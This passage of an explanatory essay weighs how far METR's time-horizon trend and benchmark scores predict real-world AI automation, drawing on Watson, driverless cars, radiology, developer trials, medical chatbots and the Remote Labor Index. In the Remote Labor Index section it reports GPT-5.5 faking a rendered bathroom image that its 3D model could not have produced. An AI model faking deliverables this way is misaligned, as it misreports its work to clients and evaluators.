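METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because an S-shaped curve fitted only to its early part can give very different ceilings. These are good reasons to describe the past with an exponential, but they do not rule out a ceiling. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and will eventually level off at 1,000 hours. When an exponential reaches 16 hours, the S-shaped curve reaches 15.8, a difference far too small to measure. When the exponential reaches 1,000 hours, the S-shaped curve is at about 500.

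An error in the starting point usually distorts a forecast less than an error in the rate. If the true horizon is 8 hours instead of 16, the forecast slips by one doubling, or 131 days at the post-2023 rate. But the error can be larger for recent models. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings.

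The arithmetic also assumes that success half the time is enough. If an employer wants 80% reliability on year-long tasks, and β stays at 0.585, the 50% horizon has to grow by another 2.4 doublings beyond one year. That adds about 210 days at the fastest rate and 490 at the slowest. The delay is the same for tasks of any length if the 80% horizon doubles at the same speed as the 50% horizon.

It is also unclear what a 2,000-hour task would be. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that can't easily be split into independent parts, so 1,000 separate one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Many people's working year consists largely of short tasks, and a system with a much shorter horizon might be able to do most of them. Other jobs require someone to remember, months later, why a decision was a mistake. METR's human timings also come from people with little or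 no knowledge of the project, but nobody remains a newcomer after working on something for a year. Comparing an AI system to such a worker makes sense for a task that takes an afternoon, but has no obvious meaning for one that takes 2,000 hours.

Careful users of the trend state these conditions. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) project the post-2023 trend to study whether companies will start to build software they now buy. They call the result "an extrapolation, not a forecast of customer switching". They distinguish three links: agents' ability to write software, the creation of usable products, and customers' decisions to stop buying. They list evidence that would count against each link. A lengthening doubling time would count against the first.

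### Whether equal multiples are equal progress

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. METR's formula builds this in by assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's data, with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂(*t*) in the formula with a flexible curve:

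log-odds of success = α − β *f*(log₂ *t*)

The function *f* can curve but cannot decrease as tasks get longer, and it is the same for every system, so it describes how human time converts into difficulty for AI. In the fitted version, difficulty rises roughly in a straight line over most of the range but barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A system that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore already close to doing 30-minute ones, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement.

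Nguyen and Fithian tested their formulas on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. Both versions they proposed predicted success better than the baseline, a variant of METR's method, on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the result does not mean that recent horizons are badly wrong.

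They also found partial support for METR's chart. Their method gives each system an ability score as well as a horizon, and the rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability at software tasks, although some of its labels in minutes are misleading. A forecaster can reasonably extend the trend in ability, but forecasting in hours also requires knowing how human time converts into difficulty for longer tasks.

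The suite's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty rises with task length beyond that. A straight line fitted to the current tasks would therefore miss a later slowdown or jump in the horizon. If ability keeps rising at the post-2023 rate but difficulty rises twice as steeply for tasks longer than 30 hours, the horizon would reach a work-year in about 1,700 days instead of 910. If tasks that take a week were about as hard for AI as tasks that take a month, a very small improvement would move the horizon from a week to a month.

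Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius always represents the same amount of extra heat. Without such a scale, we can't say how fast AI is improving. A benchmark can give good evidence that one system is better than another, but it can't establish how many times better. Measuring task length in hours doesn't solve this, because equal increases in length don't always reflect equal increases in ability, as the stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows. "Exponential progress" therefore describes the length of tasks on METR's suite, and improvement in ability might look steady or even slowing on another equally reasonable scale.

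Errors in the human timings affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the recorded times would then be too short by an amount that grows with difficulty. The public data are not enough to determine whether this happened.

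### Other kinds of work

METR does not claim that its software horizon applies to other fields. When its researchers Kwa and Cheng compared several domains in 2025, they found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is 100 times shorter than software's but doubles equally fast, that field is about 6.6 doublings behind. This is a delay of about 590 days at the post-2024 rate, or about 870 days at the post-2023 rate. If the field's horizon also doubles more slowly, the gap in hours keeps widening.

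In some fields, human time is not a useful measure of difficulty at all. Kwa and Cheng found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Mertens and colleagues (2026) then found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, using thousands of evaluations by workers. In terms of METR's formula, β is close to zero, and the horizon becomes extremely sensitive to small changes in performance:

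| | β = 0.585 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success needed on a task that the system now completes 50% of the time, for the 50% horizon to double | 64% | 52.5% |
| 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | about 5 | about 15,000 |

If β, which measures how steeply success falls with task length, is 0.1, a rise of 2.5 percentage points in success would double the horizon. An AI system's horizon could therefore grow very quickly while the system hardly becomes more useful. Forecasters should check β before extending a horizon trend in a new field.

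Horizons also vary with how a model works on a task. Reasoning models normally write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do without one. It found that models like GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of roughly three minutes, and that this horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019. At that rate, growing from three minutes to 16 hours would take more than eight years. The questions differed from METR's tasks, so the two horizons are not directly comparable, but the slower trend suggests that written reasoning and tools account for much of the recent growth.

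AI agents' success rates differ widely between types of task, even within one company's research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam uses such data to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extending METR's trend greatly overstates the length of the research tasks AI can complete in practice.

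### The dispute over failure rates

The shape of METR's curve also matters to anyone who wants to know about tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of why success falls with length. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of human work, its success declines like a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

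where *h* is the 50% horizon, or half-life. A system with a half-life of 16 hours completes half of all 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. METR's curve gives different results at both ends, even when the two agree at 16 hours:

| Human time | METR's curve (β = 0.585) | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 99% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% | 87% |
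| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 36% | 25% |
| 160 hours | 13% | 0.1% |

The difference at 160 hours matters for automation. If a program can check the results cheaply, someone could run an agent ten times on a month-long task and keep whatever works. Ten runs would have a good chance of producing at least one success at a 13% success rate, but would almost certainly be a waste of money at 0.1%.

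Later analyses seemed to favour a declining failure rate (for a summary of the debate, see Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Hamilton (2026) fitted curves in which the failure rate could rise or fall over time, and found that it fell for both humans and the best models. Ord changed his mind in February 2026, concluding that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". This would be encouraging for long tasks, because an agent that got through the early stages would be increasingly likely to finish.

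Zhao replied in November that METR's curve cannot support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose that, for some agent, half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The failure rate is constant within each kind.

| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
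|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |

Averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the agent's failure rate appear to fall from 27% in the first hour to 20% in the second and about 6% an hour between the fourth and the eighth. The apparent decline comes entirely from this mixture, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks are on easy ones, where the agent's failure rate was always low.

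Repeated attempts at the same task show whether the failure rate changes within tasks. If the rate is constant, the chance that two attempts both succeed equals the chance that one attempt succeeds at a task twice as long. This also holds for a mixture of hard and easy tasks. In the example, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 25% of the time if it is hard and 92% if it is easy, which averages 58%, the same as for one attempt at a two-hour task. If the failure rate declines within tasks, two attempts should both succeed less often than one attempt at a task twice as long, and if it rises, more often.

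In METR's data, two attempts both succeed more often than they would if they were independent. For the strongest models on the new suite, the chance of two successes typically equalled the chance of one success at a task only about 1.4 times as long. Nguyen and Fithian had found similar consistency. All of a system's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent and human time determined the chance of success.

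Zhao found no evidence that the failure rate declined for any model, and some evidence that it rose for the strongest. On the old suite, the 95% intervals for the five strongest models excluded a constant or declining rate, even when Zhao compared only attempts made at different times. The evidence for a rising rate was weaker on the new suite. When Zhao limited that suite to tasks on which METR had timed people, the intervals for the ten strongest models all included a constant rate.

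The result depends on assumptions that Zhao could not check, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The consistency also has two possible explanations, with different implications for forecasts. Mistakes may compound, making an agent more likely to fail as it goes on. Alternatively, human time may be only a loose guide to difficulty, and long tasks may be harder for AI than their length suggests for reasons unrelated to endurance. Zhao suggests testing the same task at several lengths, but METR's data do not include such variations.

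The choice between METR's curve and a constant failure rate makes little difference to the trend in the 50% horizon, because METR calculates each point from the middle of the curve. But it affects every forecast about tasks that require high reliability. For a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, METR's curve gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a constant failure rate gives about 14 minutes.

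### Too few long tasks

A curve can locate a 50% horizon well only if the suite contains tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. The new suite includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. A system with a true horizon of 60 hours would probably complete most tasks of every length in the suite. The estimate would then depend on extending the curve beyond the longest task, and a few unusual results could change it substantially.

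Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty. On the old suite, which had 14 tasks of at least eight hours, the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. On the new suite, it was 2.3 times. But by February 2026, METR (2026) already described the new suite as "nearly saturated". In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. Long tasks are expensive to build and even more expensive to time, since one attempt at a 200-hour task takes a skilled person five weeks and may fail.

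METR published a substantial update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This is evidence against the view that the trend had already ended. However, the human completion times for the longer tasks are estimates, so the new points on the chart depend more heavily on experts' guesses.

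The same update included tasks that require judgement and can't be checked automatically. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, and METR chose them for their relevance to automating AI research, but they show how a trend can continue on checkable tasks while models still do badly at work that a forecaster might expect the trend to cover. Newsroom America's example of such work is choosing a new research direction, because it can take a long time to find out whether the choice was right.

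## From test tasks to real work

Even in METR's open-ended tasks, somebody else chose the problem, wrote the instructions and decided when the work was finished. In most jobs, people have to do much of this themselves. A task, such as summarising a contract, has a defined result, while a job is a continuing responsibility for many tasks, including deciding which need doing. A paralegal who summarises a contract may first have to notice that the lawyer sent an old draft, get the right one from the other side's office and warn the client that the work will be late.

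### What tests leave out

Benchmark designers remove much of this on purpose, because otherwise they could not score the results or compare one model with another. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks that imitate paid work. In all three, a model gets one set of instructions and hands in one set of results. It can't ask the client a question or show anyone a draft. Two supply only the information the task requires, while the third, APEX-Agents, adds irrelevant files to imitate a real office computer. None includes the company policies or strategy that an employee would have to keep in mind.

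Tests with fixed instructions require a goal that is clear from the start, but a client who asks for a "modern" logo may discover what she means only after rejecting two drafts. These tests also leave out coordination, such as waiting for a colleague's figures or persuading two departments to accept the same plan.

Tests often miss rare problems because they include too few cases. If a problem occurs once in 10,000 cases, a test with 500 randomly chosen cases has only about a 5% chance of including it (1 − 0.9999<sup>500</sup>). An employee who handles 50 cases a day will meet it about once every 200 working days. A model could therefore get a perfect score on the test and still make a serious mistake about once a year in the job.

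Accountability is hard to include in any test, because nobody loses money or a licence when a model gets a benchmark question wrong. At work, somebody has to answer for mistakes, so an employer may keep paying a person to check and sign the results even if the AI system rarely errs. Brand and Burnham expect that very high scores on these benchmarks would shift professionals towards delegating and checking, as coding agents have done for programmers, without automating whole professions. The history of earlier products offers some evidence about this forecast.

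### IBM Watson

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants on the American quiz show Jeopardy!. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. The clues were full of puns and indirect hints, so the win was an achievement in processing language. But the format suited a computer. Each clue had one short answer, and IBM's researchers found that about 95% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. Watson could also stay silent when its confidence was low.

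IBM soon turned to medicine. In 2012, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York began to train Watson to recommend cancer treatments, and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas started a separate project called the Oncology Expert Advisor. Jeopardy! had tested whether Watson could find facts in written sources. Choosing a treatment also requires judging how the facts apply to a particular patient, whose records may be incomplete. Specialists often disagree about which treatment is right.

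In late 2016, auditors for the University of Texas System reported that MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million on its Watson project, including $39.2 million paid to IBM, whose first contract had been for $2.4 million. Doctors were not using the system to treat patients, and it did not work with the hospital's new electronic records. The auditors were investigating how the hospital had bought the system and expressly gave no opinion on its scientific merit, so their report does not show that Watson could not do medicine, though people often cite it as proof.

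The more direct evidence about Watson's ability is mixed. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) compared its recommendations with those of a panel of specialists for 638 breast cancers at a hospital in Bengaluru, and found agreement in 93% of cases. The standard was generous, since they counted a match even if Watson had listed the panel's choice only as "for consideration". Specialists also have little reason to consult a system that agrees with them. In the same year, the medical news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. According to the documents, the cause was that Watson had been trained on a small number of invented patients instead of real ones.

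In 2022, IBM agreed to sell its Watson Health data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Press reports put the price at more than $1 billion, after IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health companies. Most of what IBM sold came from those companies, so the price is weak evidence of the value of the technology that won the quiz.

### Driverless cars

Mitchell collected forecasts of driverless cars by 2020, which also followed real successes. In 2007, six driverless cars finished a 60-mile course through a mock town in a US military competition. In 2010, Google announced that its cars had covered 140,000 miles with people on board ready to take over. In 2015, the Guardian predicted that from 2020 each of its readers would become a "permanent backseat driver".

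Much of the remaining difficulty was in rare events, which a developer can't study without an enormous amount of driving. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is about *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives

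*n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r* = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to provide good evidence about fatal accidents. A few years of good driving by such a fleet would therefore not be enough.

Engineers can also overlook common situations. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and the safety driver was not watching the road. Federal investigators found that the software's design had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

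Driverless taxis did arrive in October 2020, when Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a service without safety drivers to the public near Phoenix. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in early 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that the company was operating in 15 US cities by October 2026. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state regulator data and found that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state in three months. At that rate, they would cover RAND's 275 million miles in about two years.

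Waymo's business is still small. It provided 15 million trips in 2025, while Uber completed about 13.5 billion. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, or about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

People still do part of the work. Hubbard reports that Waymo's staff helped its California cars remotely 161,824 times that quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. The cars carried no passenger for 47.9% of their miles. Waymo had also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until late July.

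The promise of a driverless car for every commuter by 2020 was badly wrong, but driverless cars have not failed. They now drive well enough to carry paying customers in the areas where Waymo operates. Forecasters underestimated how long it would take to get from driving well to driving well almost every time, and then to build the service city by city.

### Radiology

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. A year later, Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford reported that CheXNet, a neural network trained on about 112,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia better than four radiologists did on average in a test of 420 images. Andrew Ng, a senior member of the team, publicised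 the result by asking whether radiologists should worry about their jobs.

The test covered a single diagnosis, and the radiologists had no information about the patient besides the image. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained similar networks to detect pneumonia and found that in three of five comparisons they did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks could identify the hospital from the image, and since pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, this gave them a useful clue unrelated to the patient's lungs.

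A network that read every image perfectly would still do only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also advise other doctors on which scan to order, discuss the results with them, perform some procedures and teach. Deena Mousa, writing in Works in Progress magazine in 2025, cited a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that instantly and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.64). Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand for their work grew by less than about 56%.

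Demand for radiologists has kept growing. According to Mousa, American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025. The New York Times reported that year that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to more than 400. The use of AI also grew, with 48% of respondents to a 2024 European Society of Radiology survey using AI tools, up from 20% in 2018.

Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That fairly describes his forecast about image analysis. But his advice to stop training radiologists applied to the whole job, and a country that followed it would have lost most of a decade's new radiologists during a shortage.

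### METR's trials with software developers

Programming should be a favourable case for AI, since models do very well on coding benchmarks and programmers adopted the tools early. METR's trial, which found that developers had misjudged their own speed, tested whether this success carried over to real projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

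Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. For the 246 tasks, they calculated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

When developers could use AI, most of them worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

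| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before starting | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group simply got harder tasks. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their own code and the size of the projects.

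In the trial, code had to satisfy another developer, who might expect documentation or a particular style that a coding benchmark's tests don't check. This is one way benchmark scores can exaggerate how useful a model is. But the trial did not measure what the models could do alone, and people who know a project thoroughly have less to gain from help than newcomers do. Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not imply that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would not help in this one.

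A second trial began in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that with AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the developers probably did work faster with AI, and by more than these figures suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

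Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, while the other two take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. Using AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure no saving.

Asking developers directly avoids this problem, but self-reports are weak evidence of how much AI helps. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by 39 percentage points. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR (2026) noted that its own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they had the first trial in mind. The 19% slowdown in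 that trial is also a poor guide to current tools, because it was measured in 16 people using models from early 2025.

### From written code to released software

Even if AI makes programmers write code faster, users benefit only when somebody finishes and releases the software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They chose earlier developers because many who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

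The tools came in three generations. The first suggested code as the developer typed, the second wrote and edited code alongside the developer, and the third worked on a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure of output | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
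| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide whether the product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all.

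A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. If code and human effort matter equally, then

output = (½*c*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*h*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

where *c* is the amount of code and *h* the amount of human effort, both relative to their level before AI. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, it rises by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made for this example, but under any weights, a low elasticity puts a ceiling on what faster coding can achieve. The ceiling rises if AI also takes over some of the reviewing.

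The developers in the study chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so because they were about to start a busy project. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues compared activity before adoption and ran the same analysis on coding tools that did not use AI. Neither check suggested a serious problem, but the size of the effect on coding is still uncertain. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) uses a different method and estimates that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the US but increased code contributions by only 3.6%.

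Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces they studied, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also excludes software that companies build for their own use, where some of the missing benefit could be.

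### Medical advice from chatbots

Patients can't check a chatbot's advice the way programmers can check code by running it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 UK adults with ten invented medical scenarios in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial led from the University of Oxford and published in February 2026. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they thought might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

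Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. They also gave each scenario directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
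|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

Participants without a model chose the right action about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Much of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. Participants left important information out of their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers sampled. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, although they had named one in nearly every case when given the full scenario. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about two-thirds of the suggestions were wrong, so participants had to work out which to believe.

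The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Neither of two common tests would have predicted these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well participants did using the models. Bean, Payne and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by language models. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results were only weakly related to the humans' results.

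The participants were only partly to blame. A doctor's skill includes asking the right questions, and a model that needs a complete description from the patient lacks that skill. But the participants were acting out a scenario, so they may have left out symptoms that a person in pain would mention. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Even so, 94.9% would have been a very poor forecast of how much these models would help the public.

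### The Remote Labor Index

Benchmark designers can avoid some of these problems by testing AI on projects that people have done for money. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 240 of them, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. In one, the client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of the earbuds' features. On average, the projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less.

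An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and produces its own version of the work. Human judges compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent achieved 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects.

Brand and Burnham report that in February 2026, the best score was 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 74% on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of paid work, where experts also compare AI's work with a professional's. GDPval's tasks take people about seven hours on average, and most involve research and writing. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, video and other visual work, which models did much worse. A forecaster who had seen only GDPval would have thought AI was much closer to doing office work than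 one who had seen only the Remote Labor Index.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an automation rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Decoder and the newsletter Import AI (2026), which dates the update to July 2026, give 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. At 15.8%, Fable 5 would have completed 38 projects, more than six times as many as the best agent completed nine months earlier.

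Part of this increase may come from better testing. Brand and Burnham note that the agents in the first evaluation had only one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By the July update, they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised their work before they handed it in. The models clearly mattered too, because in this improved setup GPT-5.5 achieved only 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 only 8.3%. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50.

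The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent, which estimated GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, almost three times the humans' figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model could not have produced. A judge could discover this only by opening the model in the right software and inspecting it, which AI agents still do badly. Automatic scoring would therefore have made AI look much closer to replacing freelancers than it was.

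Mazeika and colleagues also excluded from the index freelance projects that required physical labour or contact with other people, and those whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking. They left out programming with no visible result as well, and AI would probably have done better at that than at video editing. The automation rate could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate for remote work in general. It is not the share of freelancers whom AI could replace, because freelancers also have to find clients, agree with them on the work and revise it when the clients change their minds.

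### Whether poor adoption hides capability

Optimists can reply that many of these disappointments were the fault of institutions and users. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow observed that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but American productivity growth sped up in the 1990s, after firms had reorganised around computers. On this view, we learn little about what an AI system can do when a hospital can't connect it to medical records or a patient describes only half his symptoms.

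The reply is right about some of the evidence. The number of radiologists depends on demand, regulation and liability as well as on how well AI reads images, and the MD Anderson audit was about purchasing. The reply is less convincing for the Remote Labor Index, because no employer or regulator kept the agents from doing the work, and they still failed at most projects. Slow adoption also doesn't make a failed forecast about jobs correct. A prediction that radiologists will be out of work by 2021 is wrong if hospitals adopt AI too slowly, even if the software is ready in time.

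Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing AI alone, people alone and people with AI on the same cases. Bean, Payne and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, while the AI alone did better than either group. The system had a capability that the radiologists failed to benefit from. The comparison is fair only if the AI working alone starts from the same material as everyone else, because a complete written scenario is much easier to work with than a worried patient.

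Another approach is to vary the model and the workflow independently. In this invented example, the figures are the share of cases that a team handles correctly:

| | Usual workflow | Redesigned workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 60% |
| Newer model | 42% | 80% |

The newer model seems hardly better than the older one in the usual workflow but proves much more capable in the redesigned one, which means the team had been wasting most of the improvement. If the redesign had made no difference to either model, the workflow would probably not be what was limiting the team.

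Researchers also have to decide what to randomise. METR is considering trials in which each developer uses AI for every task or for none, so that nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI best. But developers who dislike working without AI would be even less willing to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. METR's other ideas include shorter trials with higher pay and giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to include, but would make the work less realistic. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of other problems, such as participants who secretly use AI when they should not and companies that update a model during the study. It recommends treating each trial as evidence about one combination of people, tasks and AI system.

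A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows that AI can help when the workflow is redesigned around it. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to either this standard procedure or a new one, in which AI first estimated the risk and only the riskiest mammograms went to two radiologists. The new procedure required 44% fewer readings and found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the other group. Simply giving radiologists an AI opinion, as in the chest X-ray study, might have shown no benefit. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial is evidence that AI can take over the task of second reading, not that it can replace a radiologist.

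## Forecasts that extrapolated too little

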